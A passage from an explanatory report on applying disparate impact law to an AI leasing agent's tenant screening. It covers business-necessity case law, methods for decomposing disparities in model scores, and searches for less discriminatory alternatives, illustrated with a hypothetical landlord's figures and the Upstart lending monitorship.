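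An agent's reaction to dialect is hard to classify legally. It doesn't look like redlining, because no one at the landlord chose it. It also falls outside Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination, because it doesn't help the landlord predict who will pay. They note the legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein's argument that algorithmic discrimination could count as disparate treatment under Title VII's rules against stereotyping, but they leave that debate open. Even if courts treat the reaction only as disparate impact, the landlord will struggle to defend it, because marking down an excuse for its grammar serves no business need.

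The removal test works better for conversations than for written rules. The auditor can extract the bare facts of each case, such as the date, the documents and the reason for the delay, into a form and have the agent decide from the form alone. If the gap between groups shrinks, the wording or the accompanying details were contributing to it. The extraction also needs checking, since a model that misreads a dialect will fill in the form wrongly too.

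### Separating justified from unjustified paths

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to measure how much of a disparity comes through legitimate qualifications and how much through proxies. Most résumé tests insert a name into a fixed résumé, which breaks the ordinary links between a person's sex or race and their education, experience and address. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using census and survey data to keep those links realistic. Eight models then scored each résumé's fit for a job from 0 to 100.

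The method splits the effect of a trait on the score into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

The researchers call the effect through education and experience the "business necessity" path, and the effect through name and address the "redlining" path. To estimate each part, they calculate the average score in imagined populations, such as men with men's usual qualifications but women's usual names and addresses. The result can depend on which feature they change first, so they average over both orders. The same averaging would divide the landlord's 20-point gap. The income test accounted for 17 or 16 points depending on the order, so its share would be 16.5 points and the deadline's would be 3.5.

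Splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts can reveal disparities that totals miss. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored résumés for accounting jobs, men led by only 1.1 points. Their qualifications added 2.0 points, names and addresses took away 6.2, and the direct effect added 5.3. Of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait, 6 had direct and indirect effects that cancelled out almost completely. The disparity came only through qualifications in another 6 and only through names and addresses in 6 more. In 53, qualifications and proxies both had an effect.

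The direct effects are somewhat suspect because they appeared in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé didn't show the applicant's sex or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the trait from details like names. But a model that infers sex from a name is reacting to the name, so the effect should be on the redlining path. More likely, the method can't cleanly separate the two paths. It sorts first names into broad types, and very few men have a typically female name, so there is little data on applicants whose sex and name type don't match. Large effects in opposite directions, like the 5.3 and −6.2 above, are a common symptom of this problem. Their sum, about 1 point against men, is probably more reliable than either figure. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the method on a model with a deliberately added bias.

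Adding a photo to the résumé made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons. The term "direct" fits better here because a photo shows the trait itself. A leasing agent that collects a copy of each applicant's driving licence also receives a photo, whether or not the landlord wants it to count.

The split also depends on which features the auditor calls qualifications. Yu and colleagues put education on the justified path, but they say other classifications are possible. Their choice would have put Duke Power's diploma requirement on that path too, although the company lost in *Griggs* because it couldn't show that the diploma was related to the work. For the leasing agent, the landlord would surely put an income requirement of three times the full rent on the justified path, and a voucher holder who owes only $400 of that rent would object. An auditor can run the calculation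 both ways and report how much of the gap depends on that choice, but the calculation can't show which choice is right.

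## Justifying the rule

The second step of the test is to determine whether an income requirement is a legitimate qualification. The landlord has to show what the requirement achieves, and how much the landlord must show depends on the statute.

### How strict the standards are

Employment law has the strictest wording, but it doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", so courts interpret those terms through older cases. In *Douglas El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007), the Third Circuit drew two lessons from those cases. First, employers can't rely on common sense in place of evidence. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), an employer set minimum heights and weights for prison guards because guards need to be strong. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule because the employer had not specified how much strength the job required or shown that height and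 weight correlated with it. Second, employers can't require more of a good quality than the job needs on the theory that more is always better.

The Third Circuit requires a hiring test to measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully, but the test need not be perfect. In an earlier case, the court upheld a minimum aerobic capacity of 42.5 mL/kg/min for transit police recruits, even though this standard excluded more women than men. The court reasoned that an employer may demand better than a 5% to 20% chance that a recruit will succeed.

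A landlord can use a looser version of the business necessity defence than an employer can. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court called the housing defence "analogous" to business necessity. But the Fourth Circuit's *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park Limited Partnership* (2024) adopts a reading under which a policy need only serve the landlord's legitimate interests "in a significant way". That phrase comes from *Wards Cove*, and the Third Circuit reads the 1991 Act as removing the *Wards Cove* definition from employment law.

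The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had its own wording of the test since 2013, which requires a practice to be necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate" interest. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting that rule and leaving the test to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

Before 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B allowed lenders to use a practice with a disparate impact if it met a legitimate business need that they couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Its example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which would probably be lawful if the lender could show that this income was related to creditworthiness for the amount of credit involved. Our landlord's test doesn't take into account the equivalent amount, the rent the tenant will actually owe. A 1994 policy statement by federal lending agencies allowed lenders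 to cite cost and profitability but ruled out hypothetical justifications.

### A justification that succeeded and one that failed

The Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District supplies about 300 households in Arizona. In 2015 it began charging new tenants in a public housing complex a refundable deposit of $180, while other new customers paid $55. About 39% of customers in the complex were Black, compared with 3% of all district customers, according to the Tucson Weekly. In *Southwest Fair Housing Council, Inc. v. Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District* (2021), the Ninth Circuit found that the policy had a disparate impact but ruled for the district.

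The district won because of its billing records. Former tenants of the complex had left bills larger than their deposits, and the county, which owned the complex, had refused for years to pay them. *Disparate impact claim unavailable against public water utility* (Singer, 2022) notes that the unpaid bills were also higher than those in private housing. A case summary by Midpage (2021) reports that the district based the $180 deposit on the largest unpaid bill, about $184.45. The records supported the need for a deposit, the decision to single out the complex, and the amount. The evidence was weakest for the amount, because one former tenant's debt determined the deposit for everyone who moved in later, however reliably they paid their own bills.

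The landlord in the Fourth Circuit case had a much weaker justification. Waples Mobile Home Park in Virginia required every adult resident to prove legal status in the United States before the household could renew its lease. Four Latino families, each with an undocumented mother, eventually left. The park argued that renting to them exposed it to prosecution for harbouring undocumented immigrants. The court replied that the statute covers people who try to hide someone from the authorities, which ordinary landlords don't do, so the rule did not protect the park from any realistic risk.

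The park's conduct also undermined its explanation. For years it had asked only the leaseholder for documents. It began checking everyone for a reason unrelated to immigration, after it discovered unreported sex offences by tenants at other properties. When it found undocumented residents, it let them stay and charged their households an extra $100 a month, which a landlord who feared prosecution would hardly have done.

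### Why following instructions is not enough

When a refused applicant complains, the landlord may answer that the agent followed its instructions. This explains the refusal but gives no reason for the instructions.

Douglas El, the plaintiff in the Third Circuit case, drove disabled passengers for a contractor to SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority. The contractor fired him, as its contract with SEPTA required, when a background check turned up a 40-year-old murder conviction for a gang fight when he was 15. The court then considered whether SEPTA's rule was justified.

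The contract also had two conflicting clauses, one barring people with violent convictions and another that seemed to bar anyone with any conviction. The court examined the narrower clause because staff testified that they applied that one. By the same logic, our landlord has to justify the rule as the agent applies it. If the policy doesn't define income and the agent leaves out tips, the landlord needs a reason for leaving them out.

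### What counts as evidence

| Evidence | What the landlord could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether tenants with higher incomes missed fewer payments | The landlord has no payment records for people it refused |
| Losses | Unpaid rent and eviction costs per tenant | A few large debts can dominate the average |
| The threshold | Missed payments just above and just below three times the rent | There may be few tenants below the line |

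The federal employment guidelines, as summarised by the Office of Legal Counsel, recognise three ways to validate a selection procedure. Criterion-related validity means that the procedure predicts important parts of job performance. Content validity means that it resembles the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means that it measures a characteristic the job requires. A landlord's income test doesn't resemble anything a tenant does, so the landlord would need criterion-related evidence that the test predicts rent payment.

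Evidence that a rule predicts one outcome does little to justify using it to predict another. Many landlords screen with credit scores, which estimate whether someone will fall behind on a loan. The National Consumer Law Center's *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), a submission opposing HUD's proposal, quotes HUD's 2024 guidance, in which the department said it knew of no studies showing that credit scores accurately predict a successful tenancy. That guidance, which HUD has probably withdrawn since, also warned that inaccurate records may not justify a screening rule. It cited a large study in which 22% of eviction records were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history.

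To test the threshold, the landlord needs payment records from tenants who fell below it. These tenants may come from a period before the rule existed or from another building without it. The landlord can also use the records of the 35 applicants the agent approved even though they failed the rule, but the agent chose them, so they may be better risks than the applicants it refused.

### Three times the full rent

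The landlord's $4,500 minimum income means that a tenant who pays the full $1,500 rent spends at most a third of her income on it. For a tenant whose voucher reduces her share of the rent to $400, the same minimum is more than 11 times her share.

She is very unlikely to earn $4,500 a month. Under the main federal voucher programme, tenants generally pay about 30% of their adjusted income towards housing costs, so a tenant who owes $400 has an adjusted income of roughly $1,300 a month. If she earned $4,500, her share would be about $1,350 and the voucher would cover almost nothing. The income test therefore excludes almost all tenants whose vouchers pay most of the rent.

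The landlord's defense of the income test depends on whether income predicts missed payments among these tenants. Suppose the landlord owns a second building where it never applied the test, and that building's records show the invented figures below.

| Household income | Missed a payment: tenants who pay the full rent | Missed a payment: voucher tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Below the full rent | Too few tenants | 7% |
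| 1 to 2 times the full rent | 22% | 6% |
| 2 to 3 times | 13% | 6% |
| 3 times or more | 6% | Too few tenants |

For tenants who pay the full rent, missed payments fall as income rises, which gives some support for a minimum income. The landlord would need data in narrower income bands to defend a cutoff at exactly three times the rent. Among voucher tenants, income makes almost no difference, and they miss payments about as often as the unsubsidised tenants the landlord accepts. These figures would give the landlord no basis for applying the rule to voucher tenants.

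The landlord should also check how precise the figures are. If the 6% came from 200 voucher tenants, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 10%. Even at 10%, the losses could be small. The landlord loses $400 when this voucher tenant misses a month's payment and $1,500 when an unsubsidised tenant does, so the voucher tenant would have to miss payments 3.75 times as often to cost as much.

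The landlord's best reply is that a voucher can end, leaving the tenant with the whole rent. This risk is real, and the landlord can measure it. If 2% of voucher tenants lost their subsidy each year and each then left three months' rent ($4,500) unpaid, the average loss would be $90 a year per voucher tenant. The landlord would have to compare that with its losses when unsubsidised tenants lose their jobs, a risk it already accepts.

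### The agent's errors need their own defence

Even a well-supported income test would not justify the agent's mistakes, because they departed from it. Among applicants who passed the landlord's test, the agent refused 4% of group A and 12% of group B. These refusals don't serve the landlord's interest in reliable rent either, since they turn away tenants the landlord wanted.

The landlord will probably defend the use of an agent instead. An agent answers at any hour, costs less than a leasing office and gives everyone the same instructions. These are legitimate reasons to use one, but they apply equally to an agent that doesn't make three times as many mistakes about group B. The landlord would need to show that the uneven errors were hard to avoid at a reasonable cost.

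A business that cites consistency as a justification also needs evidence that its agent is consistent. In the matched-case example, 8% of decisions changed when the auditor resubmitted the same file under the same name. Even a consistent agent can treat one group worse, for example by always doubting that group's excuses.

A comparison with the leasing staff would be more persuasive. If they had wrongly refused 20% of qualified applicants in group B, the agent's 12% would be an improvement for the people who might sue. If they had wrongly refused 5%, the landlord would have gained speed while wrongly refusing more of group B. An overall accuracy figure would not show this, because an agent can make fewer mistakes in total while making more about one group. The cases above concern rules rather than errors in applying them, so it is uncertain how a court would treat this comparison.

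The agent's exceptions are harder to defend. Wanting to be flexible with late applicants explains why the landlord allows exceptions, but not why the agent granted them to 25% of group A's failing applicants and only 5% of group B's. If the agent was responding to names, the claim could become one of disparate treatment, and a business justification may not help.

### How much room a business needs

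Businesses make most decisions without a study, and many people think the law should let them. The Supreme Court wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that disparate impact liability must leave room for "practical business choices and profit-related decisions". The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona quoted those words when it first heard the water case. The Office of Legal Counsel, which holds that a rational purpose is enough to justify a rule, objects to the employment guidelines partly because they list 34 essential items for documenting a single criterion-related study. It argues that these requirements discourage new ways of hiring and push employers towards racial quotas.

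The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, especially for small firms. A landlord with 25 tenants can't show statistically that its income test works, however sensible the test is. But courts in the housing cases haven't required anything close to 34 items. The water district won with unpaid bills and correspondence, and Waples lost because its explanation was implausible. A deployer whose agent logs every decision can also match those decisions to later payments far more easily than Duke Power could have studied its diploma rule.

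The argument for deferring to a business is strongest when the question is what its goals should be. A landlord should be free to value steady rent over filling units quickly. Its opinion deserves less weight on whether its income test produces steady rent, because that is a factual question. Accepting any plausible reason would also protect businesses that hide a bad one. The National Consumer Law Center cites a landlords' lawyer who said he had long advised clients to use credit checks to screen out voucher tenants. Those clients could have said they were checking for financial responsibility.

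### Rules nobody can explain

Many deployers won't know why their rule exists. In the SEPTA case, El's lawyers questioned eight of the 11 people SEPTA had named as able to explain its policy. Neither they nor the man who drafted it could explain why SEPTA had chosen it, beyond a general concern for safety. Nor could they explain why some crimes led to a seven-year ban and others, including simple assault, to a lifetime ban.

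SEPTA won anyway. The Third Circuit held that Title VII "does not measure care in formulating hiring policies", so an employer can find its evidence after someone sues. SEPTA's experts relied on data that followed prisoners for only three years after release, but El's conviction was 40 years old. One of the experts, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, addressed this gap by stating that people with an old violent conviction remain at least slightly more likely to commit another violent crime, and that his field can't reliably predict which of them will. El didn't question the experts or hire one of his own, and the court made clear that a rebuttal could have sent the case to a jury. A deployer that plans to justify its rules later risks facing a plaintiff who does rebut its evidence.

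Staff ignore old policy clauses, as the staff at Waples did. When a business turns its policy documents into an agent's instructions, the agent may also start enforcing every clause at once. As Waples shows, a rule that a firm ignored for years is hard to present as necessary.

A threshold copied from a competitor shows only that the competitor uses it. The competitor may have different tenants or higher rents, or it may have copied the number itself. Our landlord could keep the copied figure if its own payment records supported it.

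The newest version of the problem arises when another AI drafts the agent's instructions. OpenAI's guide to building agents suggests having a model convert existing documents into instructions, and its sample prompt calls for a text without ambiguity. A model that follows this prompt will replace "good reason" with specific reasons, such as a medical emergency or a death in the family. Applicants working double shifts would then lose their extensions under a rule that no person chose. If the landlord later asks the model to explain the choice, it will produce a plausible answer, but that answer won't be a record of how the rule came about or evidence that the rule works.

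The landlord can prevent much of this by comparing the drafted instructions with its original policy, line by line, before the agent goes live. For each new condition or number, a named person should write down what need it serves and which records support it. If nobody can explain a clause, the landlord should test it before the others or delete it.

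## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if the landlord's payment records support a minimum income, a rejected applicant could win by showing that a different rule would protect the rent about as well while turning away fewer people in group B. The obvious alternative is to compare an applicant's income with the part of the rent she would pay herself.

### Who has to propose it

Courts first put the burden of proof about alternatives on employers. Soon after *Griggs*, the Fourth Circuit held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer claiming business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative would do the job with less racial impact, and three other appeals courts followed. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court described, in passing, a third step at which the complaining party could show that other selection methods would serve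 the employer's interest. Lower courts adopted the sequence, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) recounts this history and points out that the older view never quite disappeared. Under the 1978 employment guidelines, an employer who validates a test should make a reasonable search for alternatives. In 2006 the Eighth Circuit still required an employer to show that other measures "could not produce the same result". In housing, HUD put the burden of proof on alternatives on plaintiffs in 2013 because it didn't want either side to have to prove a negative.

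Under Title VII, the plaintiff must also show that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative. The verb suggests that the employer knew of the option and turned it down, though the Act doesn't specify whether an option first proposed during the lawsuit is enough. HUD's 2013 rule has no such condition, so a plaintiff only has to prove that a practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the landlord's interest.

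Courts reject speculative alternatives, so a plaintiff needs evidence that the proposal would reduce the disparity. Producing that evidence for a scoring model requires the training data, the developer's tools and someone who can use them.

A plaintiff can more easily propose an alternative to a written rule than to the agent that applies it. Any applicant the landlord has refused can suggest counting only the tenant's share of the rent, without seeing the agent's instructions. Proving that the suggestion would work is harder, because only the landlord has the other applicants' incomes and the payment records. To propose a better version of the agent, such as one with differently worded instructions, the plaintiff would have to run the agent.

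### How good the alternative has to be

The phrase "equally effective" comes from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion for four justices in *Watson*, which also treated cost as relevant. A majority adopted her wording in *Wards Cove*, but Congress then told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before that decision. By that day, the Supreme Court had not settled whether an alternative must be equally effective.

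Courts have since worded the standard in various ways. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, collects many of these wordings. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, and others require a "viable" one or one that serves the business's needs. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania read "equally effective" to mean comparable rather than identical, though a higher court reversed the decision on other grounds. HUD declined to use "equally effective" for housing, partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify.

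Courts and agencies have been just as inconsistent about cost. The *Lorillard* court wrote that avoiding some administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. Later courts have rejected alternatives with high costs, particularly where the gain was doubtful. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that HUD changed its position. In 2020 HUD wrote that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it wrote that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. In its cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggested three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue.

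A small loss of performance is therefore probably acceptable under the wording agencies have used for housing and credit, but this is much less certain in employment cases.

### The argument that businesses should search

Black and colleagues want to shift most of this work to the business. They start from model multiplicity, a finding in computer science that for most prediction problems, many models reach the same accuracy while making their mistakes about different people. Two lending models can each be right about 80% of applicants while one approves far fewer women than the other. They argue that a fairer model of equal accuracy therefore almost always exists, unless the lender happened to find the fairest one first.

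Developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy, so comparing their disparities as well adds little work. A model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate, fairer one. One proposal would therefore require a defendant to prove at the second step that it searched reasonably for such alternatives before deploying its model. The plaintiff could still propose an overlooked alternative at the third step.

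They would also require firms to have processes for obtaining or estimating people's group membership, testing for disparities before and after deployment, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. A firm should record why it stopped searching and spend more on the search when the disparity is larger. It could not defend itself by citing money already spent on the old model.

One objection to the proposal is that Congress put the burden of proving the third step on the complaining party. The proposal therefore depends on courts reviving an older reading of the second step, or on agencies that have recently moved in the opposite direction. It is also disputed whether choosing a rule partly for its effects on groups is itself discrimination. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the search could also excuse a system that nobody should use at all.

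Lenders' lawyers have complained most about the lack of a stopping point, since one more model might always be a little fairer. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. A firm can stop when

b × (expected reduction in disparity from one more model) ≤ c

where c is the cost of training another model and b is the value the firm places on reducing the disparity by one unit. If a firm values each percentage point at $2,000 and a new model costs $100, it stops when the next model should improve the gap by less than 0.05 points. The firm doesn't know the expected reduction, but their algorithm calculates an upper limit from the models trained so far. On public credit and housing data, the gains became tiny after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10.

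Because the firm chooses b, a firm that cares little about disparity can stop searching early. The rule also applies only to repeated draws from one training process fixed in advance, so our landlord could retrain a tenant-scoring model a thousand times without considering the tenant's own share of the rent.

### What the formal results establish

A firm using a simple model can sometimes settle whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives a method for linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant and approve anyone above a cut-off. The lender sets limits on the share of good borrowers it refuses and the share of bad borrowers it approves. A solver looks for the weights with the smallest disparity within those limits, and either returns a fairer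 model or proves that none exists. In tests on consumer finance data, Gillis and colleagues found that common ways of using models can cause unnecessary discrimination.

That proof covers only one dataset, and a result on past data can mean little. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an example. Adapted to our landlord, it would be a rule that approves, by name, every past tenant who paid on time, and also approves everyone who applied this year. The rule is perfectly accurate on the payment records and has no disparity among this year's applicants, but it is useless for screening anyone next year.

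Less absurd alternatives can fail for the same reason, because a long search also favors rules whose measured gaps are small by chance. Suppose the landlord tries 50 rules that all have a true gap of 20 points, each on a different set of 1,000 applicants. Chance typically moves each measured gap by nearly 3 points, so the smallest measured gap will be about 14 points. On new applicants, that rule will show a gap of about 20. Testing every rule on the same applicants reduces this effect, since much of the chance error is then common to all the rules, but doesn't remove it.

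Laufer and colleagues conclude that an alternative should count only if it can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on new people, with a significantly smaller disparity. Applying this standard in court requires judgment, because by then both sides have usually seen all the data that could be used to test the alternative. Simple rules tend to perform more consistently on new people than complicated ones, so a court should be wary of a plaintiff who offers a large neural network in place of a short formula. Counting the tenant's own share doesn't raise this concern, since it is as simple as the rule it would replace.

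They also distinguish blame from remedy. If two models looked the same before launch and the firm picked the one that turned out worse, it had no way to know which would be worse. Data from before the launch is therefore the fairer basis for deciding whether the firm was at fault. A court should use all the data, including data from after the launch, to decide what the firm should do next.

Businesses often argue that fairness must cost accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true for a fixed set of people. They define a rule's usefulness U as the share of good payers it approves minus λ times the share of bad payers it approves, where λ sets how much a bad payer matters. A rule with no disparity can match any existing rule whose usefulness is at most

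U* = 1 − min[ n₁ ÷ n₊ , λ × n₂ ÷ n₋ ] × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad payers, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of good payers in each group. With 500 people in each group, 90% and 80% good payers, and λ = 1, the smaller term in brackets is 500 ÷ 850 = 0.59 and U* is 0.94, so in this example the trade-off becomes unavoidable only for a nearly perfect rule. A landlord's rule that approves 85% of good payers and 40% of bad ones has a usefulness of only 0.45.

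This result shows only that a rule with no disparity is possible. Constructing that rule requires already knowing who will pay, so the landlord may have no practical way to find it.

Finding the fairest rule is also hard for a computer. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of cases grows. They also prove that an efficient method can get as close to the best answer as the firm likes, at least when the firm knows the whole population. If the law required an alternative to be noticeably better, a firm whose rule was already close to the best would run little risk of someone finding one.

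They then tried a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on slightly different samples, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people, and measured its disparity on another. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, the disparity between groups fell by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the disparity was small to begin with, the search did not reliably reduce it.

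Even where the search worked, the model it picked was often not the fairest on new people. It picked the fairest one in 30% to 73% of trials on the Adult data and in under 2% on the German data. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing a firm merely because it rejected a model that later proved fairer.

### A search procedure

The landlord can run the search on logged applications.

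1. List the candidates. Include changes to a clause as well as deletions. With a scoring model, try different types of model as well as variants of one, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends for mortgage lending.
2. Fix the business measure. The landlord might use the share of approved tenants who miss a payment, or the money lost per tenant.
3. Score every option on held-out cases, meaning applicants whose files played no part in designing the options. Next year's applicants are better than a random part of this year's, because conditions change.
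4. Drop any option that another option beats on both the business measure and the disparity.
5. Apply a tolerance for the loss of performance. The landlord should write it down before seeing the scores.
6. Record the options, the scores, the choice and the reasons, with dates.

In this hypothetical example, the landlord tests six versions of the written rule on past applications. The estimates for applicants the current rule rejects come mostly from the landlord's second building, which never had an income test.

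| Option | Approved, A | Approved, B | Impact ratio | Missed a payment | Beaten on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 6.0% | No |
| 2.5 times the full rent | 425 | 335 | 0.79 | 6.4% | Yes |
| No deadline | 430 | 345 | 0.80 | 6.3% | Yes |
| Three times the tenant's own share | 420 | 390 | 0.93 | 6.2% | No |
| No income test | 460 | 440 | 0.96 | 7.6% | Yes |
| Own share, no deadline | 450 | 435 | 0.97 | 6.4% | No |

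Three options remain, and the choice among them depends on the tolerance. With no tolerance, the landlord keeps the current rule. With a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points, it would switch to the tenant's own share, and with 0.5 points it would also drop the deadline.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three performance tolerances that financial firms use. Some firms accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model. Others accept one within the margin of error of the current model's performance, and others accept one that does better than the system the firm used before.

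### What the landlord can change

The six options above change only the written rule. The landlord can also change how the agent works.

| What to change | A version to try | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.5 times the rent | Replay old files as code |
| Definition of income | Count tips and child support | Replay, if the log has the amounts |
| Accepted documents | Bank statements instead of pay slips | Trial on new applicants |
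| Exceptions | A fixed list, or none | Rerun the agent on old files |
| Prompt wording | Ask every late applicant for a reason | Conversations with simulated applicants |
| Model | A newer version, or another developer's | Rerun old files and matched cases |
| Human review | Staff check every refusal | Count the reversals in each group |
| Discretion moved into code | Two extra days for anyone who asks | Replay, with assumptions about who would ask |

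Rewording the prompt is the easiest change to make, but the landlord should score it like any other change, because Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias can work in a simple test and fail when the prompt includes realistic company details.

Moving discretion into code stops a tenant's name or dialect from affecting how the agent judges an excuse. It can also lock in a bad judgment, such as a list of accepted excuses that omits double shifts. Giving two extra days to anyone who asks avoids that problem and may cost the landlord very little.

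Human review of refusals would cover 315 of the 1,000 files. It can only add approvals, so it would not remove the agent's lenient exceptions for group A. The reviewers may have their own biases, so the landlord should count their reversals by group.

Eight rule changes with two settings each make 256 combinations. Replaying them takes little compute, but the more versions the landlord tries, the more likely it is that the best result is due to chance. It is better to test each change alone, combine the two or three that helped, and check the combination on cases not used in the earlier tests.

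### Is 6.2% as good as 6.0%?

Counting only the tenant's share of the rent adds 110 approved tenants, 20 from group A and 90 from group B. The number of tenants who miss a payment rises from 42 of 700 (6.0%) to about 50 of 810 (6.2%). A court that took "equally effective" literally would reject the alternative because its missed-payment rate is higher.

However, the measurement isn't that precise. With 700 tenants, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 0.9 percentage points, so the landlord could see 5.1% one year and 6.9% the next without changing anything. The new rule would approve everyone the old rule approved, so any difference between them comes only from the 110 tenants it adds. If 10% of those tenants missed a payment instead of about 7%, the overall rate would be 6.5%.

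The choice of measure matters more than the precision of the figures. Suppose every tenant who misses a payment misses one month, and that the newcomers owe $400 a month while the others owe $1,500. The landlord then loses $63,000 under the current rule and about $66,200 under the alternative, but the loss per tenant falls from $90 to about $82. The alternative therefore looks better than the current rule when losses are measured per tenant.

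The landlord could reply that this ignores the risk of a voucher ending, which cost $90 a year per voucher tenant in the earlier example. Adding that cost for the newcomers brings the loss to about $94 per tenant. But that calculation leaves out the similar risk that unsubsidised tenants will lose their jobs. The result also depends on the number of flats, since a landlord with only 500 to fill would expect about 31 tenants to miss a payment instead of 30.

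On these figures, the alternative should count as equally effective under any standard that allows for measurement error. But a 6-point gap remains (z = 2.4), and the agent's uneven application of the rule needs a separate fix.

### How lenders search

Lenders have the most experience searching for less discriminatory alternatives. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed for their 2026 study of fair lending programmes described "drop-one" analysis, in which the firm removes one input from its model, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Several thought that drop-one no longer works for complex models.

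The leasing example shows another limit of drop-one. Deleting the deadline raises the impact ratio only to 0.80, and deleting the income test raises missed payments to 7.6%. Drop-one does not find the tenant's-share rule, because that rule keeps the income test but changes what it measures.

In many firms, modelling teams refused to accept any loss of performance. One interviewee described colleagues who insisted that a difference of 0.000001 in an accuracy score was meaningful. That interviewee and another complained that firms reject losses of performance when the aim is to reduce a disparity but tolerate the same losses elsewhere. The second interviewee gave the example of a firm that lets a model's performance slip by several percent over time before rebuilding it. A firm that tolerates a 5% decline from neglect has a weak case for rejecting a 1% decline that would reduce a disparity.

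The fair lending team usually only advises, and a business executive can reject an alternative and accept the legal risk. Many firms also hamper the search by leaving demographic data to a separate compliance team because they fear a disparate treatment claim. At one firm, model builders could be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its builders a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could run it, so that they couldn't use it to work out applicants' race.

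Interviewees mostly credited regulators' examinations, far more than lawsuits, for the searches that did happen. That is a bad sign for leasing agents, since no regulator routinely examines landlords this way, and for lending, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has stopped examining lenders on statistical evidence alone. The study left out small lenders, and people who agree to discuss fair lending may work at the more careful firms.

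### The Upstart dispute

The best public record of a search for a less discriminatory alternative concerns Upstart, whose machine-learning model uses unusual data, including applicants' education, to approve and price loans. Two advocacy groups, LDF and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that using these data would hurt Black borrowers. In December 2020, the groups and Upstart agreed that Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

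The monitor, Relman Colfax, found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', which was its threshold for starting a search for a fairer model. It tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and two candidates stood out. Upstart measures its model's error in points by testing the model on several separate slices of data and averaging the results. Relman Colfax calculated that this average was uncertain by about 10 points either way, and proposed accepting any fairer model within that range.

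| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Effect on approvals | Fairer to Black applicants | Every group above the 90% threshold |
| Borrowers accepting loans | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit of Upstart's lending partners | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

The monitor thought a court would probably find Model 2 good enough. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the original, and its extra error came from predicting early repayment. The profit estimates also assumed that the original model's predictions were true and left out rejected applicants who would have repaid. In a separate experiment, a fairer model that was 8.9 points worse on data from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor was cautious about that result because it had used some of the later data to choose which inputs to remove.

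Upstart objected to the monitor's standard for comparing models. Upstart compares two models on the same subsets of data and measures the uncertainty of the difference between them, which is much smaller than the uncertainty of either model's average. This is a better statistical test of whether one model is more accurate than the other, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business, which was the monitor's question.

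But the monitor's range shrinks as the firm tests on more data, from about 10 points with 5 slices to about 5 with 15, so a lender could narrow the set of acceptable alternatives just by running more tests. A tolerance based on money, or on the decline a firm already accepts before it rebuilds a model, wouldn't have this problem.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so nobody adopted Model 2. According to the monitor's final report, also titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but not this one. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, firms will rarely adopt one, and testing becomes "window-dressing". The current model has an advantage because the firm tuned it on the same measure used to compare them. Black and colleagues point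 out that the monitor took nearly two years even with Upstart's cooperation, and think Upstart could have found an alternative sooner and more cheaply by searching from the start.

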